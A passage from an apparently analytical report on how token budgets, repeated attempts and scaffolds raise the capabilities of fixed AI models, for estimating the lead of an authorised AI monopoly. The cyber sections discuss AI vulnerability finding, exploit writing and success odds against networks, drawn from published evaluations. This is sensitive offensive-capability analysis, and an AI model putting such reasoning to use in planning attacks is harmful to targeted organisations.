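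In its July post, AISI estimates that the 80% cyber horizon at the current frontier rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon becomes 7 times as long when the budget is 20 times as large, so e = ln 7 / ln 20 = 0.65. AISI also gives figures for one recent frontier model, and The Decoder reports a similar test by Lyptus on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

| Measurement | Success rate | Token budget | Cyber horizon | Elasticity | Effect of 10 times the tokens |
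|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, current frontier | 80% | 2.5 to 50 million | 2 to 14 hours | 0.65 | 4.5 times the horizon |
| AISI, one recent model | 80% | 2.5 to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 0.60 | 4.0 times the horizon |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2 to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 0.76 | 5.7 times the horizon |

An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling the tokens doubles the horizon. At 0.65, doubling the tokens multiplies it by about 1.6.

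The three figures are close, but they do not measure quite the same thing. AISI and Lyptus used different tasks and success rates, and an 80% horizon need not grow at the same rate as a 50% horizon. Lyptus also covered only a fivefold increase in tokens, starting from a small budget. If returns diminish at larger budgets, its elasticity will be higher than one that covers the whole range up to 50 million tokens.

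Lyptus may also have given models a second attempt along with the larger budget. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the study, Lyptus gave the larger budget only to runs that had failed. A model with a 50% chance on a task would succeed 75% of the time if given a second independent attempt, even with no more tokens than the first. If the summary is right, part of the rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours comes from repetition, and 0.76 is too high an elasticity for longer runs alone.

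AISI's 14-hour figure comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the tasks, because the longest task in its cyber suite takes 12 hours. AISI has written elsewhere that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, its newest models succeed too often for it to calculate their horizons. The starting figure, the horizon at 2.5 million tokens, is also approximate. The elasticity would be 0.75 if that horizon were 1.5 hours and 0.58 if it were 2.5 hours. The elasticity of 0.60 for the single recent model is probably the most reliable of the three, because all of that model's horizons fall within the range of the tasks.

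AISI has also studied how many tokens a task needs, using 78 of its own cyber challenges and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens any model used to succeed with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, where 1.0 would mean that a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. No model completed the 32-step network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

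If models failed only because they had too few tokens, the elasticity would be between 1.0 and 1.4, the inverse of the exponent in this relation. The values in the table are much lower, at 0.60 to 0.76, probably because longer tasks are also harder, so a model fails some of them however many tokens it has.

However, AISI's examples do not quite fit its exponent of 1.0. It writes that a model needs millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week, but with that exponent a 40-hour week would take only 40 times as many tokens as an hour. As of July, AISI had not published the details. For now, the relation is more useful for spotting a budget that is plainly too small than for calculating a horizon.

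### Older models gain less and stop sooner

A ban on training would leave excluded actors with aging models, so it matters whether old models can use large budgets. AISI's March post suggests that many could not. Models from before November 2025 tended to plateau quickly because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly. Newer ones made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

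McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern on some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while later ones generally continued. They also calculated how strongly the gain from using ten times as many tokens correlates with a model's release date. Their measure would be 1 if each newer model gained more than every older one, and about 0 if age made no difference. It was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag cyber challenges, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. These figures are rough, because every benchmark except the cyber one covered only six models. They suggest that excluded actors using old models would be at a disadvantage mainly on long jobs with tools, including cyberattacks.

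The main reason seems to be that newer models can do things that older ones cannot do even slowly. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved those tasks more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens on four. A larger budget can make up for an older model's slowness, but most of the difference has other causes.

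A model that uses up its whole token budget would not necessarily do better with a larger one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an anonymised model that hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the cyber tasks it failed on one benchmark. Raising the limit to 5 million made very little difference, probably because the model was spending its tokens without getting any closer to a solution. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, most failed runs did not reach the limit. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of them ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

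Older models are at less of a disadvantage in AISI's time horizons than its charts of success rates might suggest. With 2.5 million tokens, the frontier horizon was 2 hours, 3 times that of the recent model. With 50 million tokens, it was 14 hours, 3.5 times that of the recent model. The gap grew from about 1.3 hours to 10, but both horizons multiplied by similar amounts, which is why their elasticities are so close. The recent model was still fairly new, so the comparison is not much of a guide to a model two or three years behind.

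On all five main benchmarks, older models tended to gain more than newer ones from dividing a budget among ten attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An excluded actor with an ageing model should therefore use more of its tokens on repeated attempts, if it has a good checker.

It could also use several models. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Different models evidently fail on different tasks, so ten attempts spread over three models might well solve more tasks than ten attempts by the best one, though none of these experiments tested that.

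An excluded actor can gain from a larger token budget only once. Training has fixed how a model's success rises with tokens, so a bigger budget moves the actor towards the plateau without raising it. An actor who was already using 50 million tokens per task on the day of the ban can gain little more, except through repeated attempts. The authorised project, meanwhile, keeps producing models that can use still larger budgets. AISI found that over the past year, the frontier trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If both sides use large budgets, the frontier gap may therefore grow faster than tests on small budgets would suggest.

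### How far this applies to open-weight models

None of these sweeps covered open-weight models, which are what most excluded actors would have. AISI's separate tests give some indirect evidence. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on narrow cyber tasks with both small and large budgets, and both of those closed models were among the ten still improving at 50 million. GLM-5.2 must therefore have gained about as much from the larger budget as they did. The comparison is coarse because AISI used 70 tasks for the small budget and 96 for the large one, but it gives no sign that open-weight models plateau early on short tasks.

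On the 32-step network, however, GLM-5.2 plateaued earlier than the closed model it matched on short tasks. It used slightly fewer tokens than any other model up to step 7 but stalled at step 11, while Opus 4.6 was still making progress at 100 million tokens.

Kimi K3's average of 17 steps, a month later, is a bigger advance than it sounds, because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much more reliably than earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in the same suite. Plateauing early on long tasks looks like a weakness of particular model generations, which open-weight developers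 are overcoming as closed developers did. A ban that took effect before they finished would leave open-weight models with that weakness.

Repeated attempts could make Kimi K3 much more likely to complete the network attack, which it did in one of ten runs. If its true chance is 10% per run, 22 fresh attempts would give it a 90% chance of completing the attack at least once. The 10% is for a single task, so the problem with averages does not arise. But one success in ten runs is compatible with a true chance anywhere from less than 1% to more than 40%. A real network would also have defenders who might react to the first few failures.

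Open-weight models may need more tokens than closed ones to do the same work. In *4DCodeBench* (2026), where models write code that recreates a moving three-dimensional scene, open-weight models used an average of 39.6 million tokens per task, compared with 11.8 million for closed models. Token use was almost unrelated to score across the 18 models tested, although more reasoning did help within a single model. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.726 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.791 at its highest. If this holds for other work, a budget of 10 million tokens would accomplish less with an open-weight model. But GLM-5.2 used few tokens on the first steps of the network, so it would be wrong to assume the same reduction for every open-weight model.

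The "older" models that AISI found to plateau early came out before November 2025, but on narrow cyber tasks the open-weight GLM-5.2 matches closed models from February 2026, and Kimi K3 is stronger still. If a ban had begun in the summer of 2026, excluded actors would have kept open-weight models that could already benefit from tens of millions of tokens, at least on short tasks. Barred American developers would also have kept some of the models that gained most in these experiments.

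The gain an open-weight model gets from longer runs and repeated attempts depends mostly on the token budget at which it stops improving. Lyptus's results imply a 50% cyber horizon of perhaps an hour and a half for the best open-weight model it tested, with 2 million tokens. At an elasticity of 0.60, that horizon reaches about 4 hours if the model stops improving at 10 million tokens, and about 10 hours if it continues to improve up to 50 million. Raising the elasticity to 0.76 with the 10 million limit gives only about 5 hours. An analyst with limited time should therefore run the open-weight models that excluded actors hold with larger and larger budgets until their success rates stop rising, on both long and short tasks.

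## Measure what tools and scaffolds add

McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their scaffold simple, so their results don't show how much a better one would add. Other researchers have kept the model the same and changed the software around it. Their results range from no measurable improvement to nearly three times the score, and much of the difference comes from what they compared the new scaffold with.

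### A scaffold at work

Suppose a small museum wants a model to fix a booking program that puts some visits on the wrong day. On its own, a model takes in text and produces text. It could suggest a likely cause, but it couldn't open the program or test the suggestion. Davidson and colleagues list several kinds of work that are poorly suited to this arrangement, including jobs with many parts, trial and error, and anything that requires storing information and retrieving it later.

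A scaffold first prompts the model to write a plan to reproduce the fault, find the cause, change the code and run the tests. The scaffold keeps this plan in the model's context throughout the job, because a model can lose track of the overall goal over many small steps.

Next, the model writes a command to search the code for every place that handles dates. The model can only produce text, so the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. From then on, the model works from the actual code instead of guesswork.

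The search shows that the fault affects only bookings made from abroad, and the model records this in a file of notes. Its weights don't change as it works, so it has no other lasting memory. After many commands, the record of the job approaches the size of the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. The scaffold then replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. A cruder scaffold deletes the oldest text, including anything useful in it.

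After the model changes the code, the scaffold runs the museum's tests, and two of them fail. The scaffold returns the error messages, and the model keeps trying until the tests pass or the tokens run out. Without the scaffold, the model would have handed over the faulty version with no sign that anything was wrong.

Scaffolds differ in how much they add to this loop. METR (2026) describes ReAct, one of the simplest, in which the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. In Triframe, which METR also uses, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before every action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

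Google's system for research mathematics is much more elaborate. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that divides a project into goals and assigns each to another coordinator. These coordinators can start further agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. The agents share files, review one another's work and keep a permanent record of failed approaches.

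### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with one on a history quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains from enhancements such as tools and scaffolds into training compute, in the first systematic estimate of how much these methods add. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without it would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

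For example, Google trained two versions of its PaLM model on the same amount of text, one with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and one with 540 billion. The larger version took about 9 times as much compute to train. On school mathematics problems, prompting the smaller version to reason step by step improved its score by more than switching to the larger version did, so the gain from the prompt was equivalent to using at least 9 times as much training compute.

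Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results, without running their own experiments, for five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. According to the study's summary, some enhancements are worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost of training. The summary also gives 5 to 30 times as the typical range.

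Those ranges mix gains that need no training with gains from fine-tuning. The table separates the two for some of the main examples and gives the one-time compute as a share of the original training compute.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training-free** | | | |
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to more than 26, depending on the test | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
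| Prompt to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| **With fine-tuning** | | | |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | None to more than 20, depending on the test | 0.1% | Unchanged |
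| WebGPT, a model trained to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A second model trained to judge 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 across several tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

All the training-free methods in the table increase the compute needed for each use, while most of the methods that use fine-tuning do not. An excluded actor who avoids even a small amount of training therefore needs extra compute on every task to get the improvement.

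The evidence on scaffolds themselves is thin. LATS is the only one in the survey with a measured gain on a standard test. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with LATS beat its successor, GPT-4, with only a basic prompt, even though GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train. This is close to what a monopoly would worry about, but GPT-4 did not have the scaffold, and an authorised project could use LATS too.

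For most other scaffolds, Davidson and colleagues could not calculate a gain, because the model could not do the task at all without the scaffold. For example, no amount of extra training compute would let a model run a program if nothing connects it to a computer. They did compare two scaffolds, LATS and ReAct, on a question-answering test and got a gain of about 400. They call this very uncertain because they had only two data points to estimate how scores rise with training compute.

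The models in these studies date from 2020 to 2023, before reasoning models. Developers now train models to reason at length and to use tools, so any recent model that an excluded actor holds already includes the gain from a step-by-step prompt. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from that prompt when they repeated the estimate with newer models. They also suspect that researchers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own methods.

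An analyst also cannot multiply the gains in the table together, because two methods often fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining methods for the same task, though they had too little data to measure them. A scaffold with a gain of 10 and a prompt with a gain of 9 might together give a gain of much less than 90.

### The same model in different scaffolds

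More recent comparisons use models that already reason and use tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, not just on the share of games solved.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's scaffold kept the reasoning and used compaction, and the model needed a sixth as many output tokens.

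ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, made a similar comparison in September 2026, testing GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds on unpublished games. Its standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the whole test at each level of reasoning effort. The table rounds the costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

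| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

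Astra's best score rose from 62.7% in the standard scaffold to 99.9% with the adapter. Extra computation cannot explain the improvement, since Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved in both scaffolds. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the standard scaffold by 34 points.

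However, an analyst shouldn't conclude from this evidence that excluded actors could gain a further 37 points. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and its ordinary products already keep it there, so the better scaffold mostly removed a handicap the test had imposed. A similar handicap in a test of excluded actors' models would make the safe period look longer than it is, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can keep all of its reasoning text and remove the handicap.

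Reports of Astra's result often compare its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the comparison itself, warns that Sol's figure came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% in that scaffold, well above the 38.3% that Sol achieved with the better scaffold on the public games, where Sol's scores are higher. So on this benchmark, a better scaffold made up less than half of the difference between an older model and a newer one.

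Tools can help a model in ways that better memory does not. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no such help. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, so they are much easier to model in code than most real work.

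Another way to improve a scaffold is to produce many different answers and get better at choosing among them. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that produces up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, using text reasoning for some, images of the puzzle for others and code for the rest. Three judges, each a call to a language model, then read the reasoning behind all the candidates and pick the best two.

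In ARC Prize's verified test, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54.2% and 54.0%. Land built the final version with GPT-5.2 and a preview of Gemini 3, so it combined the strengths of two developers' models and made many more attempts. In a separate run on 120 public puzzles, the judges got seven more items right than a majority vote would have, a gain of about 6 percentage points at most. Most of the improvement over single models therefore probably came from the variety of candidate answers.

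The judges matter because a solver cannot test its answer to the new grid. When Land had the models revise their answers repeatedly or follow prescriptive templates, the candidates became more alike and results got worse. On one puzzle, all 29 candidates were wrong, so the judges had no correct answer to choose.

The AI co-mathematician shows a larger gain on harder work. In May 2026 it scored 48% on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, then a record, while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. Zheng and colleagues did no special training for the system. But the base model had a token cap, while the co-mathematician could also use Deep Think, Google's more intensive reasoning mode. The 29-point difference therefore reflects extra inference compute and a stronger reasoning mode as well as the scaffold. Adding it to a separate gain from longer runs would count some of the improvement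 twice.

### Thirty-six dollars of compute

Results from large companies and expensive models are weak evidence of what a small excluded actor could do. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues tested an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 security exercises from a competition for high school students. They improved its success rate by more than 40% using eight hours on one H100 processor, which cost less than $36.

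The average success rate on a single attempt was 58%, so a 40% improvement for $36 means reaching about 81%. A second attempt alone could produce that gain if the model had a 58% chance on every exercise, because at least one of two independent attempts would then succeed 82% of the time. In practice, its chances varied between exercises, so repetition would have helped less. Still, a comparison between one attempt and several measures much more than the quality of the scaffold, because it includes the benefit of extra attempts.

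Wei and colleagues tested five methods. Two of them, repeated attempts and longer runs, needed no change to the scaffold. In the third, the model rewrote the task prompt after a failure, and in the fourth, it rewrote the scaffold's whole workflow. The fifth required training, because it fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs.

Rewriting the prompt worked best, ahead of plain repetition. This seems to contradict Land's finding that repeated revision made results worse on ARC-AGI-2. The results probably differ because in a security exercise the model could tell immediately whether an attempt had succeeded, so it could keep trying new approaches until one worked. On ARC-AGI-2, the model had to judge for itself whether a revision was an improvement.

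Rewriting the workflow also raised single-attempt success, but progress was erratic because each new version got only a rough score on a small set of practice exercises. When failed attempts have lasting effects on the environment, the actor may get only one try, so workflow changes made in advance matter more. They also take more compute to develop. Wei and colleagues conclude that at small budgets, the main risk comes from methods that need repeated fresh attempts at the same problem.

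The benchmark is for beginners, so a gain on it does not show that the model could do professional work. The study is better evidence about who can make such improvements. Nobody gave the model expert advice or access to a stronger model, and almost any individual could have paid the computing bill.

### Do better scaffolds still matter?

Developers have spent years training their models to plan, use tools and correct errors. If that training has worked, elaborate scaffolds may add almost nothing beyond what a basic loop provides.

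METR tested two commercial scaffolds that their makers had tuned for their own models. It compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5 in both. To see how much the results depended on chance, it recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Codex may have been slightly worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

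A limited token budget does not seem to explain the result. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens, and METR repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million because the success rate had not clearly levelled off. The time horizon barely changed. METR also read the transcripts of tasks where the commercial scaffolds did much worse and fixed the scores where its own software had rejected correct answers.

Careful engineering may not have helped because companies design Claude Code and Codex mainly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks had no user. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes submitted a poor solution because it had reached the end of its plan. METR thinks better prompts could moderately improve the agents. METR also ran Codex with the general GPT-5 model, and a version trained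 for Codex might have done better.

This is good evidence that replacing one competent scaffold with another adds little on long software tasks. It is much weaker evidence that scaffolds are unnecessary, because ReAct also gives the model tools and shows it their results. METR also did not test anything like Land's system, which spends most of its budget on a wide range of candidate answers.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that training will make scaffolds redundant. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that some scaffolds let a model compute things it could not compute in a single pass. The paper's example amounts to deciding whether any route leads from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets.

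In the scaffolded version, the scaffold does all the searching, and the model only looks up whether a street runs directly from one given junction to another. The scaffold uses these lookups to find the junctions reachable from the start, then the ones reachable from those, and keeps a list of those it has visited. On a map with N junctions, it needs at most N² lookups to determine whether a route exists.

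Without the scaffold, a model has to decide from the whole map at once. Gai and colleagues prove that no model can do this correctly for every map if it has a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision, and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. A class of shallow circuits called TC⁰ can simulate such models.

The proof also assumes that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve every problem in NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it can guess. Most specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The route problem is among the hardest in NL, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NL, contrary to the assumption.

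The model may write out reasoning before it answers, but the permitted length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the limit were ten times the base-2 logarithm, an input of a million symbols would allow about 200 tokens, and doubling the input would allow ten more. There are few enough possible texts of this length for a TC⁰ circuit to check them all in parallel, so the reasoning gives the model no fundamentally new ability.

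Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out training every benefit of a search scaffold into a model that must answer almost immediately. Reasoning models can write far more before they answer, and Gai and colleagues note that longer reasoning can change what a model is able to compute. The theorem therefore does not show that a scaffold will beat a reasoning model on a long run. It also does not show how often real tasks resemble the hardest route problems.

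The experiments tested whether training could transfer a scaffold's benefit to the model itself in practice. A scaffold generated successful solutions, and a model of the same size was then trained to reproduce the whole process in one pass. With Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics, a scaffold that made 85 calls to the model reached 43.6%, while the trained copy levelled off near 36%. Starting from a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In a separate arithmetic experiment, a model trained to write out nearly all the steps also matched its scaffold.

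One of their results supports the case for redundancy. QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers trained intensively to prove olympiad theorems. Scaffolds that made seven or fewer calls did not clearly improve its performance. Only a much larger scaffold did, and its described structure implies 40 calls. Specialised training seems to have already provided the gains that small scaffolds would otherwise add, leaving only those that require many more calls.

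These findings affect the two measures of the monopoly's lead differently. An authorised project can train larger models and let them reason for longer, so its models may well learn to do most of what today's scaffolds do for them. The ban prevents excluded actors from doing the same, so they will still need scaffolds to get that benefit from their older models. If the project's new models plan and search well by themselves, a public scaffold will help excluded actors more than it helps the project, and the frontier gap will narrow somewhat.

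The safe period depends on how much further a scaffold can push the fixed models that excluded actors hold, not on whether the project's next model still needs the scaffold. METR's result is therefore more relevant than any forecast about future models, because it shows that two existing models gained nothing measurable from more elaborate scaffolds.

### What to add to the estimate

A fair test of a scaffold compares it with a baseline that has the same model, token budget, number of attempts and checker. The baseline should be a simple loop with tools and working memory, since almost any excluded actor could set one up. Many published scores for open-weight models, including Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, already used more scaffolding than this baseline.

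METR's results suggest that a better scaffold adds almost nothing to the time horizon on long software tasks, so the multiplier is about 1. A multiplier of 2 is also worth trying, because scaffolds that search among many candidates might do better where a reliable checker exists. That figure is a judgement, not a measured value. Doubling would raise the estimated cyber horizon for an open-weight model using 50 million tokens from 10 hours to 20.

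Scaffolds could also keep improving after the ban begins, whereas an excluded actor gains from a larger token budget only once. Davidson and colleagues thought that simple ways of choosing among answers, such as a majority vote, might give one-off gains, but that tools and agent designs had much more room to improve. Land developed his system over several months, using AI models to help write the code and explore designs, and then published all of it. A test on the first day of a ban therefore gives a lower bound on what the same weights could do later, and analysts would need to repeat it whenever a substantially better public scaffold appeared.

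## Check which dangerous capabilities respond

The gains measured so far come from mathematics, programming, puzzles and cyber exercises. Some of the harms that a monopoly exists to prevent involve quite different activities, so an analyst who applies the cyber multiplier to all of them will badly overestimate some. Three questions help to sort the hazards before anyone pays for expensive tests. Is there a quick, reliable checker? Can someone repeat a failed attempt without penalty? Does the model already have the knowledge the task requires?

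Slow checks limit the number of attempts. A check that takes a minute allows about 525,000 attempts a year, one after another, while a check that takes two weeks allows 26. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 26 attempts give only a 23% chance of at least one success. With the one-minute check, the first success comes in less than two hours on average. People can run slow checks side by side, but each one needs its own space, materials and staff.

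The consequences of failure matter just as much. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure ends the whole effort with probability d, for example because the target notices and shuts the attacker out. Someone who keeps trying until they succeed or have to stop will succeed with probability p / (p + d(1 − p)). If p is 10% and failures never end the effort, they eventually succeed. If half of all failures end it, their chance drops to 18%. If every failure does, their chance is 10%, the same as for a single attempt.

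Longer runs mostly draw on knowledge the model gained in training, and a search tool can add published information. Neither supplies skills that people learn by doing and rarely write down. In practice, a task that the model completes in 2 of 50 runs is a good candidate for repetition, but one that it never completes probably isn't.

One bad answer is enough to keep the gain small. A perfect checker is little use to someone who gets a single attempt.

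### Cyberattacks

The answers differ between the stages of an attack. Someone looking for flaws in a program, or trying to turn a flaw into a working exploit, can practise on a private copy and see whether each attempt worked, and nobody else learns of the failures. On a live network, the attacker still gets a clear result, but the defenders may see the failures too.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gives some evidence that the extra compute helps attackers more than defenders. On Cybench, a set of offensive security challenges, success rose with both money and tokens spent. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, larger budgets and more tool use brought no meaningful improvement, and the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, spent less than some models it beat. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and defenders who scan their own code for flaws can use the same checkers as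 attackers.

Finding flaws is the stage with the most public evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to a group of partner organisations because of the model's offensive skill, and published a few of the flaws it had found. Two security companies then tried to find the same flaws with models anyone could use. If those models could find them, restricting the strongest model would protect less than it seems to.

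In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports the test by AISLE, the company he founded. He gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the flawed function from the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found the flaw in a single response without tools. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, only one of the eight gave the full explanation, and one classified the code as safe.

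After a reader questioned the FreeBSD result, Fort showed six of the models the repaired version of the function, three times each. They reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and three of the models did so every time. The eight-out-of-eight result is therefore weaker than it looks, because a model that reports a flaw in both versions has not shown that it can tell flawed code from safe code. Fort concludes that the software around the model has to sort real findings from false ones.

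The other company used much larger models. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source scaffold on five of Anthropic's examples, three times each. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and another in a cryptography library in every run. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, also in every run. Both models got partial results on the other two examples. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

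The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covered both studies, but its headline about small open models fits only AISLE's. Vidoc Security's result is more relevant to barred developers, who would still have access to commercial models as strong as those Vidoc used. The result may also apply to other excluded actors, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 has matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks.

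The main objection to these replications is that the companies told the models where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE's models received the relevant code and hints about the kind of flaw. Vidoc Security's models divided up the file themselves, but the company had chosen it. Both studies therefore tested detection but not the search through a large body of code, which can run to hundreds of thousands of files. Neither produced a working exploit. Fort calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

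AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, answers part of the objection. It reports that AISLE's scanning software found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly without hand-picked extracts, using models as small as the one with 3.6 billion active parameters. An outside test, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, partly supports this. It ran the same software on about 50 files, using two open-weight models on local hardware. Both models seemed to have missed the flaw at first. A second run found it, but among many false reports.

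A better checker can reduce false reports, because someone can try to trigger each suspected flaw on a private copy. Extra compute and a good scaffold should help with this testing. Without it, a scan that wrongly flagged only 1% of 100,000 files would leave a person with 1,000 false reports to read.

Writing exploits seems to depend more on the strength of the model. Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible answers, but he didn't test any of them. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 fell far short of the strongest models at exploiting real flaws. Exploits are easy to check reliably and easy to retry, so the gap is more likely due to missing skill than to a lack of feedback. More attempts would help only on flaws where the model sometimes gets close.

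Some evidence also suggests that Mythos made a difference that cheaper models had not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. If cheap models and a clever scaffold were enough, the rise could have come much earlier. But some of the rise may reflect effort rather than ability, since Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits to look for flaws, and other people probably looked harder after the announcement.

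Both replications come from companies, AISLE and Vidoc Security, that sell security products built around other developers' models. They therefore have a stake in their shared conclusion that the system around the model matters more than the model. Their results may still be right, and AISLE published its transcripts, but the general conclusion deserves more caution than the individual findings.

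The evidence is much weaker for live networks. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and they are also small and give the model a foothold at the start, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute says it cannot tell from these results how the models would do against defended systems, and it planned to add active defences to its tests. If Kimi K3's one success in ten simulated runs meant a 10% chance per attempt against a real network, and half of all failures ended the campaign, its chance of eventually succeeding would be 18%, as in the earlier example.

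That calculation applies to one particular target. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays can move on to another after each failure, so the penalty for failure is small. Repeated attempts therefore help indiscriminate criminals more than they help someone attacking one well-guarded power station. An analyst should estimate the two separately.

### Biology and chemistry

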